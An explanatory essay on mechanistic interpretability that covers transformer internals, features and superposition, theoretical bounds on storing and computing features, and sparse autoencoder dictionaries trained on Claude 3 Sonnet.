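# Can the geometry of learned representations yield a complete map of a neural network's computation?

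## What a complete map of a network's computation would contain

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network does by examining the numbers inside it. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets by repeated small corrections on large amounts of data. People write the training procedure but not the algorithm it produces, or, as Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares interpretability to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. So far researchers have recovered parts of these algorithms. Some researchers want a complete account, which would identify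 every internal variable and explain every operation on those variables.

### Inside a transformer

Weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers that the network computes from each input. In the simplest kind of network, a neuron multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. A layer is a set of neurons that do this in parallel.

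Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Every layer then adds something to the list at each position in the text. The running total is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

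The additions come from two kinds of component. If r is the stream at one position, and one leaves out a rescaling step, then each block of the transformer computes

r′ = r + (the sum of the attention heads' outputs)

r_next = r′ + MLP(r′)

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes how strongly the current position should draw on each earlier one, then transforms the information at those positions and adds it, weighted accordingly, to the stream at the current position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) consists of ordinary neurons and works on one position at a time. After the last block, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

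The stream has to carry the results of far more neurons than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues give its width as hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the MLP layers so far contain about 100 neurons for each dimension of the stream.

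### Directions and features

You can plot the activations of a three-neuron layer as a point in three-dimensional space. Activation space extends this to a layer of any size, with one dimension per neuron. Much of interpretability relies on the observation that a concept often corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the dot product of the activations with that direction is enough to read the concept.

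Suppose that the three-neuron layer represents "this text is French" along the direction v = (0.8, −0.6, 0). We can read the variable by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of v and adding the results, which gives the dot product. A French sentence with activations (4, 2, 1) gives 3.2 − 1.2 + 0 = 2. An English sentence with activations (3, 4, 1) gives 2.4 − 2.4 + 0 = 0. The variable depends on a combination of the first two neurons. Neither is a "French neuron" by itself, because the first fires for both sentences and the second fires more for the English one. We can also write the variable by moving the activations along v. Adding 2v to the English activations gives (4.6, 2.8, 1), which reads as 2, and any later component that relies on this dot product will now process the text as French. Changing activations during a run to change the output is called steering.

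Each component that takes input from the residual stream first multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights, which amounts to computing many such dot products at once. Elhage and colleagues conclude that one could rotate the entire stream, along with all the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behavior. The individual coordinates of the stream therefore have no special meaning. The rotation preserves lengths and angles, which are what geometry studies.

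A feature is a variable that the network itself represents, such as "this text is French", rather than one that only the researcher cares about. Between 2016 and 2019, many researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to extract properties like sentence length or syntactic category from activations. A probe can succeed even when the network doesn't use the property, so Barez and colleagues treat a plain probe as evidence about what can be decoded, but not about the mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, describes features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses. Researchers need evidence to identify features, whereas they can identify attention heads and neurons directly from the architecture.

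### Where the programme began

The idea that a network might represent one concept across several units goes back at least to Geoffrey Hinton's work in 1986. The current programme took shape with *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, who had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons in an image classifier called InceptionV1. They made three claims, which they labelled speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They modelled the list on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they had only anecdotal evidence for their own last claim, which they called universality.

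A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. The clearest example from Olah and colleagues was a family of neurons that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. Each neuron has strong positive weights from simpler curve detectors arranged along the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation, so one can work out from the weights how it detects curves. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. For the most demanding one, they set all the weights by hand, using only their understanding of the algorithm, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

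Other neurons responded to several unrelated things. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons, called polysemantic, make circuits hard to interpret because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each is in effect 25 connections. Olah and colleagues suspected superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions by letting the feature directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, which is the error in reading one feature when others that overlap with it are active. Their evidence was a car detector whose signal seemed to spread in the next layer across neurons that mostly detect dogs, though others have since disputed this interpretation.

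Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features have directions at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features do not interfere with each other.

### Three things that go by the name of a map

A catalogue of features lists what a network represents, but even a complete one would not show how the network computes one feature from another. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the best-known example, in which researchers at Anthropic extracted millions of candidate features from the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet, including some that relate to bias, sycophancy and deception. They used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions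 from recorded activations.

A causal account of one output explains why the network gave a particular answer to a particular prompt. Circuit research usually tries to explain one narrow behaviour across many prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines a circuit in this tradition as a sparse subgraph of the model's components that is responsible for a given behaviour. Even a thousand of these separate accounts might leave out something that the network's answer to the next prompt depends on.

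To be complete in the sense that reverse engineering requires, an account of a network's computation must cover every input the network could receive, including strange ones. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) come close to this standard in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs". But their definition also counts knowledge that serves "other practical goals", such as better control. Researchers are divided in roughly the same way. Barez and colleagues describe one camp that works on monitoring and steering without waiting for full understanding, and another that insists on a complete causal account even if it takes a lot of resources.

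### Four tests for a map

A network's weights and the code that runs them already give a complete account of its computation, since together they specify it exactly on every input. But they explain almost nothing. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) observes that complete knowledge of a network's low-level components leaves its behaviour opaque.

Even a tiny model can have a complete map that is too large to be useful. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, only an embedding followed by an unembedding. It can predict the next token from the current one alone ("Obama" after "Barack"), so its whole computation fits in a table of scores for pairs of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that table has 2.5 billion entries. Four tests cover most of what researchers ask of a useful map.

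Coverage is the share of the network's computation that a map accounts for. Researchers could measure it as the share of weights that the map explains, the share of inputs on which it holds, or the share of performance that remains when the map is run in place of the network. These measures can give very different figures for the same map. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found no accepted metric for completeness, and judged that research had so far dissected only toy models or small fragments of larger networks. Even these fragments are not fully explained. In the curve circuit, for example, Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

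A map is faithful if it describes the process the network uses, rather than another process with the same output. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* separates behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the structure of the explanation also matches the model's mechanisms. It is easy to train networks that behave the same but work differently. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 small recurrent networks trained to track whether a sequence of bits has contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, so their outputs alone could not distinguish them. To find the part of each network that carries the answer, the experimenters replaced the activations of a set of units with those from a different input and checked whether the output changed accordingly.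 The smallest set that passed this check more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

Matching outputs is therefore weak evidence for a map. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The lowest requires only that some decoder with access to the activations estimates the feature better than a chosen predictor that does not use them. A substitute that preserves the model's behaviour reaches the fourth level. The top level requires an account that predicts how both the output and the network's internals respond to changes it was not fitted to.

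A map of a network is unique if independent attempts to map that network would all produce it. (Universality, the last claim in *Zoom In*, concerns different networks.) *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits could replicate one behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could be causally aligned with the same network. If researchers get different maps from one network, they may have made mistakes, or the network may have more than one correct description, and researchers cannot determine which from the standard criteria.

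A map is comprehensible if a person, with or without the help of tools, can use it to predict and explain the network's behaviour. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a related notion, legibility, which is the extent to which researchers and engineers can understand how an AI represents concepts internally. Olah and colleagues proposed a practical check for small circuits: anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will change when the weights are edited.

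Doing well on one of these tests can mean doing badly on another. The raw weights have perfect coverage and faithfulness but are not comprehensible. A simple account of one behaviour is comprehensible but has poor coverage and faithfulness. It is not obvious that any description of a large network can do well on all four tests, and much of the disagreement over complete maps is about whether one can.

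### Why geometry might help

*The World Inside Neural Networks* (May 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the plainest argument for looking to geometry. Ordinary programs keep information in data structures, such as stacks and lookup tables, and apply operators that compute new data structures from old ones. Someone who tried to work out how a laptop sorts a list of numbers without knowing what bits are could make some progress but could not explain it fully. Goodfire holds that "geometric structures are the data structures of neural networks", and that a full explanation must cover both representation and computation. Engineers who understood both, the company argues, could know exactly when a model will fail, and could debug and audit it with confidence.

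This is a persuasive argument that geometry is necessary. If a network stores a quantity as a position along a curve, a map that lists a hundred unrelated directions misdescribes what the network computes with. But Goodfire's own division into halves implies that geometry is not enough. Sharkey and colleagues raise the same difficulty about current methods. They argue that activations interact with a network's mechanisms, but the weights and nonlinearities implement those mechanisms, and that the field has paid little attention to how the weights produce the structure researchers find in activations.

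The months of the year show why a complete map needs the network's operations as well as its geometry. Language models arrange the months in a loop, with January next to both December and February. A model could answer "what is four months after November?" by moving four steps round the loop. It could also look the answer up in a stored table, and the loop would then reflect only that neighbouring months appear in similar sentences. To find out which it does, researchers have to change a month's position on the loop and check whether the answer changes to match, or trace the weights that take the position as input. Goodfire expects that knowing the shape will make the operation much easier to find, but that is a prediction about research and has to be checked case by case.

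## How many features a layer can hold and how many it can compute

A complete map must list a network's features, and a layer may have far more features than neurons. How many more depends on whether the layer only stores features or also computes new ones.

The usual model of storage starts with n features in a layer of m dimensions. Feature number i has a direction w_i and a value f_i, which is zero when the feature is absent. The layer's activations h are the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. If one writes the directions side by side as the columns of a matrix W, the model becomes

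h = Wf

To read feature i, one can take the dot product of h with w_i. If all the directions have length 1, this gives

f_i + (the sum of f_j × (w_i · w_j) over all other features j)

The first term is the correct value and the rest is interference. The dot products are the entries of the matrix WᵀW, which has ones along its diagonal. Each off-diagonal entry shows how strongly one feature disturbs the reading of another. If n is no larger than m, the directions can all be at right angles, which makes every off-diagonal entry zero. If n is larger, some directions have to overlap. Shi and colleagues give n(n − m)/m as the minimum sum of the squared off-diagonal entries. For five features in two dimensions, that is 7.5 across 20 entries, or a typical overlap of about 0.6.

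A network can store a feature along one direction and read it along another, so a map of its computation needs both. Suppose it stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Reading "cat" along (1, −1) and "happy" along (0, 1) recovers both exactly, because each reading direction is at right angles to the other feature's storage direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that these right angles are the main requirement for linear reading, and that the storage directions themselves can be highly correlated.

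### Two features on one axis

The smallest case of superposition has two features and one dimension. Let each feature be 0 or 1, with directions +1 and −1, so that h = f_1 − f_2. The overlap is −1, the largest possible in magnitude. A decoder (any procedure that recovers feature values from activations) can still read the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

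| Active features | h | Reading of first | Reading of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder is right in the first three rows. In the last row the features cancel, so it misses both. It can also get intermediate values wrong. If the features have values 0.9 and 0.4, it outputs 0.5 and 0.

Whether two features should share a dimension depends on how often they occur together. If each is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on one input in 400. Sharing the dimension then produces an average of 0.005 errors per input. Giving the whole dimension to the first feature and ignoring the second would produce 0.05, ten times as many. Shi and colleagues calculate that sharing produces fewer errors whenever each feature is active less than half the time.

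With the ReLU, the decoder recovers about 95% of each feature's variance at the 5% rate, whereas the best linear decoder without it recovers only half, however rare the features are. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

### What small networks learn to do

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can find such arrangements by itself. Their network used a learned matrix W to compress a list of features f into fewer dimensions, then approximately reconstructed the list as ReLU(WᵀWf + b), where b is a learned offset. They varied the features' importance, which is how heavily the training loss weights errors in each one, and their sparsity, which is the share of inputs on which a feature is zero.

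When the network had two dimensions for five features, how it stored them depended on their sparsity. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored the four most important features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The network switched abruptly between ignoring a feature and storing it in superposition. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change.

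Larger versions produced triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. One can measure how much of a dimension each feature gets by

D_i = |w_i|⁴ / (the sum of (w_i · w_j)² over all features j, including i)

A feature that overlaps with no other gets 1. Each feature gets 1/2 in an opposite pair, 2/3 in a triangle, 3/4 in a tetrahedron and 2/5 in a pentagon.

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) explain why the shapes are so regular. In their worked example, a three-dimensional layer stores "rock", "paper" and "scissors" as a triangle in one plane and "heads" and "tails" as opposite directions on the remaining axis. Each of the first three features has a 2/3 share of a dimension and each of the other two has a 1/2 share, so together they use all three dimensions (3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3). They prove that when the toy model's features fill its capacity in this way,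 each feature lies within one subspace and does not interfere with features in other subspaces. One can find these subspaces from the matrix WWᵀ, which does not change when the features are renumbered, whereas WᵀW does.

These shapes depend on the set-up. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model with a different objective in which the features form one large shared block, and features that tend to occur together can form circles. They also describe networks that have enough dimensions to give every feature its own, but still develop polysemantic neurons because the random starting weights placed several features on the same neuron.

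Elhage and colleagues hypothesised that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger, sparser networks in which every feature has its own neuron. If they are right, a complete map would describe the larger network. But they wrote that it was "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy models to real networks.

### How wide a layer has to be

At most m directions in an m-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another. If each pair is allowed a small fixed overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with m. This consequence of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is a common reason for thinking that layers can hold enormous numbers of features. But it concerns pairs of directions, while a layer has to hold sums of them, and two different sums can be equal even if the directions are as far apart as possible.

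Three unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane can represent three features. Each pair of vectors has a dot product of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the dot products of the activations with the three vectors are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero and recovers the feature exactly. If all three features are active with the same value, their vectors sum to zero. The activations are then the same as when no feature is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

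*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. If the three directions stand for red, green and blue, a dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) map to the same point. The salmon is the dark red plus equal amounts of all three colours, which cancel. If at most two of the three can be active at once, each point matches exactly one colour, but the plane can't represent salmon or white.

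Any claim about capacity must therefore specify how sparse the features are. If at most k of the n features are active on any input, the width a layer needs depends on the decoder.

The simplest decoder uses one fixed dot product per feature. Garg and colleagues prove that a width of order k² log n is enough for this decoder. They choose directions so that no two overlap by more than ε/k, where ε is the largest error allowed. Since at most k features are active, the total interference stays below ε. They also prove that this width is nearly optimal, because it must be at least of order (k²/log k) × log(n/k), even if the network reads features along different directions from those in which it stores them.

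Basis pursuit, a decoding method from compressed sensing, can recover the features from a narrower layer. Of all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed activations, it picks the one with the smallest total absolute value. For suitable W, it recovers the features exactly at a width of order k log(n/k). Doubling the number of features active at once roughly quadruples the width needed with fixed dot products, but only about doubles the width needed with basis pursuit. For a fixed k, both methods still allow n to grow exponentially with the width.

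The result on dot products requires the error to stay below ε even in the worst case, across every input with at most k active features and all values between −1 and 1. A layer that may fail on rare combinations of features can hold more. Ivanitskiy and colleagues compare the two standards for the decoder from the toy models, asking only that it identify which features are active. Well-chosen directions allow about √m active features if the decoder must succeed on every combination, but about m/log n if the combinations are random and it may fail on a few. Ignoring constant factors, a layer with 10,000 dimensions (m) and a million features (n) could handle roughly 100 active features by the stricter standard and 700 by the looser one.

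### From storing to computing

A layer may be able to store more features than it can compute. Most theoretical work on this difference uses the logical AND. For example, given the features "this is a question" and "this is about dogs", the layer has to compute "this is a question about dogs". If the two features are 0 or 1, one neuron can do this by computing ReLU(f_1 + f_2 − 1), which equals 1 only if both are active. The question is how many neurons a layer needs to compute many ANDs.

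Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bound by a counting argument. If an architecture can do any of T different tasks depending on its weights, each task needs different weights, so the weights must hold about log₂ T bits. In their family of tasks, each task is to compute the ANDs of q chosen pairs of features and output the results in a chosen order. Ten pairs can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so specifying the order alone takes almost 22 bits. For large q, the number of bits grows as q log q.

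A network with a fixed number of m × m weight matrices, and a fixed number of bits per weight, can store about m² bits. It therefore needs at least about √(q log q) neurons to compute q features, which means that m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m features. Without constant factors, that is around ten million features for 10,000 neurons. The bound holds even if the network is wrong on almost half of a specified set of inputs, because one can choose many tasks whose correct outputs differ from one another on most of that set. *Compressed Computation*, a 2025 study of a toy model trained on ANDs, concludes from this bound that networks are likely to face strong pressure to use as few neurons as possible for each computation.

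Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to the bound, with about √q log q neurons. In its simplest form, each AND gets a random set of neurons, which they call an output channel. Each neuron in the channel adds the AND's two inputs and subtracts 1, so after the ReLU it is active only if both inputs are. Channels overlap, so neurons in other channels sometimes activate too. Further weights average over each channel, which dilutes these stray signals, and a threshold then removes them. This works best when each input feeds only a few ANDs, and inputs that feed many need a different method. According to Adler and Shavit, later work found output channels in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

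### Computing every AND at once

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied a task that looks harder. The task, which they call universal AND, is to compute the AND of every pair of n features. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons.

Their construction uses far fewer neurons. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features, with weight 1 and an offset of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of features A and B, one averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both.

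Suppose that 20 neurons connect to both A and B, and that one of them also connects to C. If only A and B are active, all 20 neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If only A is active, they all output 0. If only A and C are active, the neuron connected to C outputs 1 and the average is 0.05, which is easy to tell from 1. This interference shrinks as the layer gets wider, because a smaller share of the neurons connected to any pair of features also connects to a given third feature.

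For a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log n if each input feature has its own dimension, and roughly as √n if the inputs are themselves in superposition. These rates apply as n becomes very large. Shi and colleagues point out that the first guarantee contains the factor (log₂ n)⁸, which is about 25 billion for a million features. That is fewer than the 500 billion pairs of features, but it isn't a practical estimate for any real layer.

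In networks with many layers, small errors also compound from one layer to the next. Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct errors between the steps of the computation. This lets a network imitate a deep logical circuit n features wide using about n^(2/3) neurons per layer, as long as few features are active at a time. They mention weak evidence that real networks correct errors too. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, small changes to the activations often have little effect on the output.

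Universal AND is compatible with Adler and Shavit's lower bound, even though it computes about n²/2 outputs with only about √n neurons and the bound would seem to require about n. The bound counts the bits needed to select one task from a large family, but for a given n there is only one universal-AND task, so selecting it takes no bits. Their version of the bound for outputs in any order shows this too, because it contains the logarithm of the ratio of possible pairs to requested pairs, and this logarithm is zero when the task includes every pair.

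A universal-AND layer makes many potential features available, but selecting among them still takes parameters. If a later layer uses a particular thousand of the 499,500 ANDs, its weights have to encode which ones and what to do with them.

### The dispute over 100 functions in 50 neurons

These constructions show what weights could do, but researchers also want examples of networks that learned to compute in superposition. One of the best-known candidates turned out to have another explanation.

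Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a small network on 100 input features, each usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1. The network had to output the ReLU of each feature, but it had only 50 neurons. Giving 50 features a neuron each and ignoring the rest would produce an average squared error of 0.0833 per feature. The trained network had a lower error, apparently because it spread its neurons over all 100 features. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation and suspected that it might differ subtly from computation in superposition, because the solution seemed to depend less on sparsity than they expected.

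Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The inputs entered a 1,000-dimensional stream along random directions that were nearly but not exactly at right angles, so each input leaked slightly into the others. They showed algebraically that the neurons were in effect learning ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes a little of each input into the targets for the others. The network's better score came from this mixing term.

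Their experiments support this explanation. When they set M to zero, the network did no better than the obvious solution. A network trained with mixing also dropped to that level as soon as they continued training it without mixing. When they used random mixing of increasing strength, the advantage grew up to a strength of about 0.03 and then declined. They did not fully work out how the network used the mixing, and a solution they built by hand from M alone reproduced only part of the advantage.

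Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then found a way to make the network share its neurons. (Heimersheim is a co-author of all three papers.) They removed the source of the mixing and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square, which penalizes large errors more. Under squared error, two errors of 0.7 give almost the same loss as one error of 1 and one of 0 (0.98 against 1). Under the fourth power they give about half the loss (0.48 against 1), so training favors handling every feature fairly well.

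With squared error, the network still handled half the features perfectly and ignored the other half. With fourth-power error, it handled all 100 about equally well, and the other exponents tested, from 2.5 to 8, gave similar results. The obvious solution had a fourth-power loss 28 times that of the network trained with fourth-power error. Adding a constant offset for the ignored features only reduced this to 26 times.

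Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also explained how the network did it. Each feature activates five to seven neurons, which form its codeword, and each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. The weights from a feature to the neurons in its codeword are large and positive (0.34 on average), and its weights to the other neurons are slightly negative. The output weights approximately invert this code. To test the explanation, they took the activations that one feature produced and moved them to the neurons in another feature's codeword. In every pair they tested, the strongest output switched to the second feature.

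They then replaced all the weights with a simplified version that kept the codewords but used only three numbers: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. Its loss was only 1.13 times that of the trained network. This is close to a complete map of a very small network. It reduces the 10,000 weights to three numbers and a table of about 550 entries showing which neurons belong to which feature. Codewords designed to overlap as little as possible worked about as well, so the table seems to follow no deep rule, and a reader of the map would have to look the entries up.

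The map is still incomplete. The large weights vary in ways that slightly affect performance, and the researchers could explain only about two thirds of this variation, using the number of codewords that share each neuron. The network also has only one hidden layer, and its designers knew its task in advance.

### Why a readable feature may be unused

Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide, untrained layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable by a dot product, provided that few features are active at once. This result affects nearly all research that reads features from activations.

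A simplified version with weights of +1 and −1 shows why. Four neurons cover all the possible pairs of weights from features A and B. A readout adds the outputs of the neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts the others.

| Weights from A and B | Sign in readout | Output if only A is active | Output if both are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | + | 1 | 2 |
| +1, −1 | − | 1 | 0 |
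| −1, +1 | − | 0 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | + | 0 | 0 |

If only A is active, the readout is 1 − 1 = 0, and by symmetry the same holds for B. If both are active, it is 2, so half the readout is exactly A AND B. In a large random layer the combinations do not balance perfectly, but averaging over enough neurons makes the error arbitrarily small.

A probe for "A and B" on such a layer could score very well even if no later part of the network uses the result. Hänni and colleagues suggest this might explain why earlier work found that probes can read arbitrary logical combinations of concepts from language models. They also advise caution about how many of the features found by sparse autoencoders are active parts of the model's computation.

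As with the loop of months, researchers have to trace the later weights or change a feature during a run to find out whether the network uses it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made such a change in their codeword test.

A probe may score highly on a feature that the next layer could not use. Hänni and colleagues distinguish features that a flat boundary can separate from features that a dot product recovers with a small error. Two features can be separable by such thin margins that no following layer of neurons makes their AND separable. If a dot product recovers both features with a small error, two neurons are enough to make it separable.

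### Limits on the network and limits on the observer

The near-quadratic bound for dot products mainly limits the network. A neuron in the next layer can only take a dot product, add an offset and apply its nonlinear rule. Garg and colleagues show that the offset and the nonlinear rule do not significantly raise the number of features a layer can make available in this way. The ReLU that made the two features on one axis recoverable therefore helps in particular arrangements but does not change the general rate.

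An observer outside the network does not have this limit. A researcher can run basis pursuit on recorded activations and may recover features that no single neuron in the next layer could pick out. These features would be present in the layer, but the network could use them only after decoding them over several layers. Basis pursuit also requires knowing W, which nobody knows for a trained network. Learning the directions from activations alone is a separate problem with its own conditions. Collisions like the one between dark red and salmon limit both the network and the observer.

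The bound on computing matters more for the size of a map than the bounds on storage. Anthropic's researchers thought that the twelve million or so features they had found in Claude 3 Sonnet were probably orders of magnitude short of the full number. Before Adler and Shavit, no result ruled out a number exponential in the number of neurons, which would be too many for any map to list. They conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimate of the number of features a network computes. If this is true of trained language models, a complete list is possible in principle, but it could have billions of entries. To make it comprehensible, researchers would have to find general rules that replace most of the list.

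The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform any task in a family, while a trained model computes one particular function, which might have a much shorter description. The matching constructions assume that features are 0 or 1 and that very few are active at once, and Adler and Shavit's construction grows exponentially with the number of active features. These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In the 50-neuron network, training on squared error did not find them, but changing the exponent in the error did. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

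## Sparse dictionaries and the computation they leave unexplained

Nobody knows the feature directions of a trained language model, so researchers try to learn them from recorded activations. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. This method depends on the assumption that few features are active at once.

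### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

One unit of the dictionary is a latent. Many papers call latents "features", but a latent may or may not match a variable that the network represents. Given the activations x, the encoder computes a value for each latent:

z_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

Here e_i is the direction along which the latent reads the activations, and b_i is an offset. The decoder multiplies each value by a second direction, d_i, and adds the results to a constant c:

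x̂ = c + (the sum of z_i × d_i over all latents i)

Training adjusts the directions, the offsets and the constant to minimize the average of this loss:

|x − x̂|² + λ × (the sum of z_i × |d_i| over all latents i)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes each active latent in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the factor |d_i|, the length of the decoder direction, training could reduce the penalty by making the values tiny and the directions long. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this loss to build the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

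When several descriptions fit the activations equally well, the sparsity penalty determines which one the autoencoder learns to use. In the example of three colours in a plane, dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) produce the same activations. Latents for red, green and blue can reconstruct them perfectly with either set of values, but the penalty is λ/3 for dark red and 7λ/3 for salmon. A well-trained autoencoder therefore encodes the activations as dark red. This is correct if few colours are active at once, but wrong whenever the input was salmon.

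The sparsity penalty also makes the latents' values too low. Suppose a single latent has a direction of length 1 and a correct value of 1, and λ is 0.2. A value of 1 gives a loss of 0.20, all from the penalty. A value of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.19, with 0.01 from the error and 0.18 from the penalty. The value that minimizes the loss is always λ/2 too low, and a latent whose correct value is below λ/2 is set to zero. Templeton and colleagues believe that this effect, called shrinkage, significantly harms sparse autoencoders. Some later designs control the number of active latents more directly. TopK keeps the k largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero, BatchTopK applies the same limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU gives latents learned thresholds.

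### Naming latents and testing the names

Researchers name a latent by looking for what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common, or by asking a language model to do so. Templeton and colleagues tested some of these names by taking about 1,000 activations of each latent and having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well the text matched the name. One latent, which they named after the Golden Gate Bridge, responded most strongly to references to the bridge and more weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the dictionary only on text.

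These ratings measure whether the concept is present when the latent is active. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure the reverse, whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present, because they had no unbiased way to generate texts about a concept. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and this latent was the most active one each time.

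Researchers can test whether the network uses a latent by steering with it. Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

A latent for errors in code passed a more varied set of tests. It was active on misspelled variable names in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid function inputs, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers fixed it at a high value, the model produced an error message for working code. When they fixed it at a large negative value and gave the model faulty code, it gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. Using another latent, active on functions that add numbers, they made the model treat a multiplication function as addition and answer 3 instead of 2 for the inputs 1 and 2.

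Setting a latent to five or ten times its normal maximum pushes the activations outside their usual range. The experiments therefore show that later layers respond to these directions in a way that fits the latents' names, but they are weaker evidence about what the latents do at ordinary strength.

Removing a latent from a normal run tests this more directly. Templeton and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and measured how much removing each latent lowered the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The Lakers latent ranked only 70th by activity and the California latent 97th, so a list of the most active latents on a prompt can miss most of the computation. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they somewhat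 cherry-picked this example, and that on other prompts the important latents mostly concerned the input or output and did not reveal intermediate steps.

### How much of Claude 3 Sonnet the dictionaries covered

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Dead latents made up 2% of the smallest dictionary and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live latents.

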